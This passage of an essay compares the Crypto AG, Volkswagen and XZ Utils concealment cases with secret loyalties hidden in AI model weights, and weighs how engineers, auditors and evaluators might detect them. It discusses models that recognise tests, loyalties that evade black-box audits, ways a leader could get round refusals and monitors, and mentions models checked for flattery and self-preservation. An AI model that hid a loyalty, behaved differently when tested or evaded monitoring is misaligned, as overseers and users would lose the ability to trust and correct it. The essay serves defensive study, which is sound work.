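In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that an existing version of the software did nothing but beat the test, and that they absolutely couldn't use it in that form. That autumn, lower-level engineers objected, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development. In November the department head decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

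Volkswagen later dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three more for taking part or failing to supervise others who did. More people may have known, including employees of an engineering contractor who helped create the software. *United States v. Volkswagen*, the Department of Justice's list of the criminal cases, also includes charges against a former department head at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. But one supervisor who knew oversaw about 10,000 employees, most of whom presumably did not know.

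In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They used a document to explain this to two supervisors, who both told them to destroy it. Engineers then improved the software by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does in a laboratory test. Some employees objected again, and a supervisor again overruled them.

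Outsiders exposed the difference between Volkswagen cars' emissions in tests and on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three cars while driving them, and the two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and the company gave regulators false explanations for 17 months.

Regulators kept asking more specific questions, ran their own tests and threatened not to approve the 2016 models. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have kept the secret at a meeting with California's regulator on August 19, 2015. But an employee at the meeting disobeyed instructions and revealed that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. Volkswagen admitted the cheating two weeks later.

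### XZ Utils

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to XZ Utils. Other correspondents, probably fake, pressed its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the first release with a backdoor came out on February 24, 2024. On many Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

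Collin seems not to have known. *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (FOSS Force, July 2026) reported that nobody had identified the culprit.

Any engineer could read the project's public code, but one part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release, and the rest looked like ordinary test files. Richard W.M. Jones, who worked on the package for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote on its mailing list that even days of inspecting the release would very probably not have revealed the backdoor.

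Several engineers saw symptoms of the backdoor. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024) records 112 memory errors in a test that should have produced none. On March 4 Jones couldn't reproduce them with XZ's own tests. He later saw the problem in his own projects, and Fedora's team reported it to Jia Tan. To stop the errors, the team also turned off a feature in both affected versions of Fedora. This disabled the backdoor, although the team didn't know it was there. On March 9 Jia Tan released a version that fixed the errors but kept the backdoor. The team then turned the feature back on in one of the two Fedora versions, which presumably re-enabled the backdoor.

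Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor on March 28. In a comment in *A backdoor in xz*, posted as andresfreund (2024), he wrote that he was running speed tests when he noticed failed login attempts using a surprising amount of processor time. He traced this to XZ and then remembered an odd error in his automated tests a few weeks before. His account differs from the common one, in which he noticed slow logins. He wrote that finding the backdoor "required a lot of coincidences".

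Freund published a warning the next day, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He reported that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it, and noted that he wasn't a security researcher. According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), the compromised program was weeks away from becoming part of two major versions of Linux, Debian and Red Hat.

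The table compares the three cases. Its times start from the first rigged electronic machine in one case, the first affected sales in another and the first release with a backdoor in the third.

| | Crypto AG | Volkswagen | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was hidden** | Weaknesses in the ciphers | Software that recognised emissions tests | A way to run commands on other people's computers |
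| **Who knew** | The spy agencies and a few executives | Several supervisors, some engineers and some of a contractor's staff | Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan |
| **What ordinary engineers could see** | The algorithms, but not who had ordered them | Everything for those who built it, probably little for the rest | The public code and the packaged release |
| **Who found it** | Its engineers found the flaws, and journalists found the reason | University researchers measured the effect, and an employee revealed the cause | An engineer with no role in the project |
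| **Clue** | Codes that were too easy to break | Far higher emissions on the road than in the test | Unexpected use of the processor |
| **Time to exposure** | 27 years to the television report, 53 to the full story | About five years to the road results, six to the admission | 33 days |

### Code and weights

Suspicious behaviour is easier to trace to its source in ordinary software than in a model. Once Freund suspected XZ, he could follow the program step by step until he reached instructions that didn't belong there. Caflisch and Spoerndli could likewise work out how each step of a cipher depended on the others. An engineer who suspects that a model favours Garrow, the invented chief executive, can't trace a gentle summary to a readable instruction in the weights.

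The XZ case also suggests that people overestimate how much readable code protects them. Anyone could have inspected the release, yet nobody found the backdoor for 33 days, and Jones didn't think a careful reading would have helped. Being able to read the code mattered most after Freund had found a clue that something was wrong.

A loyalty in the weights also wouldn't add work for the processor, as the XZ backdoor did. A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word whatever values its weights have, so a loyal model would run about as fast as an honest one. It might take longer if it wrote more reasoning, but otherwise the signs would have to be in what it wrote.

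Those signs would also be harder to judge. Two cars were enough to show a problem because they far exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. No such limit exists for how favorably a model treats a chief executive, and an engineer may need hundreds of conversations to detect a slight preference for Garrow.

But she can have those conversations. Sending a model the same request 500 times with one name changed is much cheaper than fitting measuring equipment to a car. Millions of people may also use the model, and if enough of them compared the answers they got, they might find a loyalty that no single user could see.

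Wide use doesn't guarantee this, though. Crypto's customers were governments with a lot to lose, and some became suspicious. In 1982 Argentina concluded that its Crypto machines had compromised its communications during the Falklands War. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician whom the spy agencies had recruited. He blamed an outdated device and insisted that the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

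### The official test and the small anomaly

In all three cases, whoever hid the function had prepared for inspection. Crypto's owners required weaknesses that the usual statistical tests couldn't detect and that executives could pass off as human error. Volkswagen's engineers knew the exact driving pattern that regulators used in their tests, because it was published. The XZ backdoor seems to have stayed inactive when it detected certain tools for examining software. An AI company would face the same problem with a model that can detect when it is being tested.

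Comparing the product's behaviour under different conditions worked better. The university researchers tested the same cars in the laboratory and on the road, and Freund timed logins with and without the suspect version of XZ. Engineers could likewise compare a model's answers in tests with its answers in real work, and its treatment of Garrow with its treatment of other executives. They wouldn't need to know how the hidden function works, but they would need to find a condition in which it changes the model's behaviour.

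While California's regulator was still questioning Volkswagen about its smaller engines, it asked Audi whether the larger ones had the same problem. Audi employees said they didn't. The regulator approved the cars with the larger engines the next day, but those cars had a defeat device too. An engineer who found favouritism in one version of a model should likewise test related versions instead of relying on the company's assurance.

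Many of the useful clues came from people who were trying to fix something else. Freund wanted cleaner speed tests, and Volkswagen's engineers wanted to know why parts were failing. An engineer at an AI company is also more likely to come across a secret loyalty while fixing a bad summary than by searching for it. Freund could investigate everything on his own machine, but she probably can't trace the clue as far because the weights, training data and records are divided among other people.

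### Telling the wrong person

Early warnings often helped the people who were hiding the function. Fedora's team told Jia Tan about the memory errors, and Jia Tan removed them. Volkswagen's engineers told their supervisors that the software was damaging cars, and the company made the software recognise tests more reliably. When Crypto's engineers kept asking questions, the spy agencies recruited Widman to design weaknesses that were harder to detect. His reputation also made it difficult for anyone in the company to argue with him.

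Someone who reported a suspicious summary about Garrow to the team that had installed the loyalty might get the same result. The team could thank her and fix only that kind of summary, and she would have no reason to keep looking.

Freund avoided this by telling Debian and a private security list instead of the XZ project, because someone with control of the project appeared to be involved. Debian withdrew the compromised version the same day. Freund also had evidence that other engineers could check for themselves, and none of them worked for Jia Tan.

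The engineers at Crypto and Volkswagen had good evidence too, but they gave it to managers who already knew or who wanted the project to continue. A better test would not have saved Frutiger's job. At Volkswagen, the truth came out when regulators could refuse to approve the next year's cars and an employee was willing to disobey orders. If Garrow runs the company, an engineer may have proof that would convince any independent expert and still accomplish nothing by reporting it to her manager.

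### The cases nobody has found

These cases can't show how often hidden functions come to light, because people can study only the ones that did. The CIA used money from Crypto to secretly buy a second encryption company and support a third. The histories that Miller obtained contain no details about either, and perhaps no engineer at those companies ever found out. In 2024 someone wrote on Fedora's mailing list that XZ was the only case "that we know about" in which an eager maintainer had turned out to be malicious.

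The missing cases also make exposure look faster than it is. Suppose 100 companies each hid a function 20 years ago, and each secret has a 5% chance of coming out in any year. About 64 would be public by now, and someone who studied only those would conclude that such secrets last about nine years on average. The true average is 20 years, because the other 36 secrets would still be hidden after 20 years.

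Other missing cases would make engineers look more effective, but nobody knows how many there are. If a programmer persuades her manager to drop a cheating function before release, there is no scandal to study, and an employee who refuses to write one may never mention it outside the company.

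## What would give ordinary staff a better chance?

Ordinary staff would have a better chance if more of them could read the live prompts and the model's training history, and if they could report a suspicion to someone the chief executive doesn't control. Measures that would allow this take up the company's time or reduce its secrecy, and a determined chief executive could weaken most of them.

### Seeing the live prompts

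The easiest measure is probably to let every engineer read the exact prompts, routing rules and filters in use, with a history of who changed them. xAI published Grok's prompts for a time, so a company would struggle to justify hiding its prompts from its own staff. The prompts could also contain a clue to a loyalty in the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone could swap in a system prompt containing the password for a backdoor. An engineer who read that prompt might wonder what the odd phrase was for.

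Garrow, the invented chief executive, could ask for an exception, perhaps for a customer whose work is secret. But engineers who had always been able to read the whole configuration would notice that part of it was missing.

The risk of theft makes it harder to justify giving more staff access to training code and data. A thief has to copy terabytes to steal a model's weights, but RAND, an American research organisation, notes that the insights behind a model are in code, documents and people's heads. Those insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A company might therefore show all its engineers a list of training stages, with an owner and a purpose for each, and let a smaller group from several teams read the data and code.

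### Approvals and records

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar at Forethought recommend that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work, and that several people review all the code. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each release, and someone independent to check that customers get the authorised model. They would also log who approved each release, what testing took place and how the model was supposed to behave. An engineer could compare the model's behaviour with that last entry. If the entry doesn't include being gentle with executives and the model is gentle with Garrow, she can report a discrepancy, which is harder to dismiss than her opinion of a summary.

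Kwon and colleagues say that strict access rules should cover executives too. This is the hardest part to achieve. Pistillo and colleagues say that chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees are among the senior people who now make the most consequential decisions. A second approval adds little protection if the second approver also answers to Garrow. An approver whom only the board could dismiss would be better.

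Approvals also slow work down. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so the company has a strong reason to remove human steps. People who must approve hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them. Requiring several approvers for only a few actions, such as adding a training stage, changing a grader or releasing a model, might work better.

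These records also need protection, for example in storage that lets people add entries but not alter them, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. Saving the full state of a model at every training step would take too much storage, but a list of stages, files and approvals would take very little. Garrow could still order staff not to log a project, but if the engineer could see the list, she could at least ask about the gap.

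### Audits for loyalty to named leaders

A secret loyalty has to serve someone in particular, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a "distinct but tractable defensive foothold". Kwon and colleagues therefore want companies to include tests for loyalty to specific people in their internal safety audits, with matched controls. If the company routinely tested its models for loyalty to its own leaders, its largest investors and prominent politicians, an engineer wouldn't have to accuse anyone to get Garrow included.

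Such an audit would need to do more than question the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, detection stayed low overall even when auditors knew the principal, and Lamerton and Roger consider screening the training data a primary line of defence. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that the one team that failed in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game could only query the model, which is all that most outside auditors can do. Davidson and his colleagues would give auditors the weights, the training data and the training code. Ideally, they would also provide the code that generated the data, along with that code's full history of changes, because installing a loyalty may require unusual techniques that are easier to spot there.

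They also propose having a red team try to insert a loyalty under realistic conditions. This would test whether the company's audits could catch one, and Banerjee thinks such exercises could teach defenders what tampering looks like. But the company would then have to guard a deliberately disloyal model, and a few more employees would know how to make one.

The auditors would also have to vary the test questions and keep them from Garrow, which an internal team might find difficult.

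### Other companies' models

An engineer can run a simple version of Banerjee's comparison between companies' models herself for very little money. Garrow can't change a competitor's model, but he can forbid staff to send it confidential documents.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's models, in an exercise announced in August 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test properly. They looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. PYMNTS doesn't list hidden loyalties among the areas tested, but the companies could add them to a future exercise.

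If one company pulls far ahead, as Banerjee expects, cross-checking will work less well, though how much less will depend on the task. A weaker model could still show whether the leading model's summary of a news story had left something out. It might be no help in judging whether the leading model had subtly sabotaged advanced AI research, and that sabotage could matter much more.

### Models that refuse and report

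Davidson and his colleagues want companies to train AI systems to refuse to help insert a secret loyalty, and to have them alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. A company could extend those alerts to attempts to install a loyalty. These measures might restore part of the check that automation removes, since a leader who no longer needs ten engineers would still need an AI system that didn't refuse the work.

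Garrow might get round this by using a version of the model without the usual refusals. Davidson and his colleagues suggest requiring several people's permission to use such versions, or not training them at all. But they note that technical staff often fine-tune models for research, and any fine-tuning could remove the refusals. Garrow could also split the job into requests that each looked innocent, so they recommend reviewing patterns of use over many sessions.

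False alarms would be a problem too. A researcher building a disloyal model to test detection tools would ask for much the same help as Garrow, and a model that refused to help her would obstruct research that might expose him. Companies may also dislike a model that reports its users. PYMNTS lists whistleblowing among the problems that Anthropic and OpenAI looked for in each other's models. Someone who can tamper with a model might also be able to compromise the in-house system that monitors it.

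Davidson and his colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures. They still expect the measures to help, partly because some leaders would install a secret loyalty only if it were easy, and partly because a leader acting alone can't remove all of them. For example, if a government made audits a condition of buying the model, Garrow couldn't drop the audits without breaking the contract.

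### What companies and governments have adopted

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded that outsiders had no reliable way to check leading developers' safety and security claims. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea.

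Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

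According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), one of the terms lets Anthropic's employees share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories. This could matter a great deal to ordinary staff, because an engineer can take a suspicion to someone who doesn't work for the company. The exclusions could still limit what the engineer can share, since a loyalty might show up mainly in customers' conversations, and a chief executive might have lawyers claim privilege over the relevant records.

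Six people also can't look at everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. Embedded evaluators may also lack independence. The first one Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

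Contact with outside evaluators has become a source of conflict at OpenAI. CNBC reported in October that the company had dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If an engineer there shares that fear, she may keep a suspicion about Garrow to herself, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

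Governments have asked for less. The voluntary White House accord of September 29 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, doesn't specify what that means. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

It isn't clear that any of these measures would require an auditor to look for a hidden loyalty. METR's reviews of October 20 and November 5 concern misalignment in high-stakes settings and the risks of automated research. An evaluator looking for misalignment might come across a loyalty, but might also never think to compare how the model treats two executives. On October 22, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They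 found new vulnerabilities, so outsiders can discover weaknesses in a company's safeguards when it lets them try.

### An engineer's enquiry

Suppose a product engineer notices that her company's model has summarized a news story about Garrow without its most damaging paragraph. She makes the same request 40 times about him and 40 times about Ellery, the invented head of a similar company. The model omits that paragraph 24 times for Garrow and 12 times for Ellery. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 such tests.

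She can investigate one innocent explanation without anyone's permission, which is that the model favours its maker. *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, a blog post, describes a 2025 study in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated options linked to their own company and its chief executive above equivalent alternatives. When the researchers told a model that a competitor had made it, its preference switched to the competitor. The engineer can test for this by writing a system prompt that says Ellery's company made the model. If the model now protects Ellery, she has probably found this ordinary favouritism.

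If her company's model still protects Garrow while two competitors' models treat the men alike, she has good evidence that something about that model favours him. The table shows what she could find out next.

| Her question | Without the measures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the cause in the prompt, router or filters?** | She can read her own product's prompt and has to ask other teams about the rest. | She reads the live configuration and its recent changes, and finds nothing about Garrow. |
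| **When did it start?** | She can test an older model only if she still has access to one. | Auditors test saved versions and find the first that favours him. |
| **What changed then?** | Colleagues may not know, or may not be allowed to tell her. | The list of stages includes "summary tone fixes", with an owner, a dataset and two approvers. |
| **What did that step teach the model?** | She probably can't see the data. | Auditors find 3,000 gentle summaries, mostly of stories about Garrow. |
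| **Who wanted it?** | She can only guess. | The approvers can say what reason they were given, and logs of requests to AI may show who gave the instruction. |
| **Whom can she tell?** | She can tell her manager, who may answer to Garrow. | She can also tell an outside evaluator or a board member. |

Without the measures, she would probably file a bug report, and a narrow fix for such summaries could end her enquiry.

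With them, the company could retrain a copy from the version before "summary tone fixes", leaving out the 3,000 summaries. If the copy treated Garrow and Ellery alike, the summaries almost certainly caused the original model to treat them differently. That still wouldn't prove that Garrow asked for the summaries. The approvers might say, perhaps truthfully, that the legal department was worried about libel.

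Her enquiry also began with a lucky observation. If the model had favoured Garrow only when helping to prepare a board vote, she would have had no odd summary to test. A routine audit might still have found the loyalty if the auditors had thought to include a board vote.
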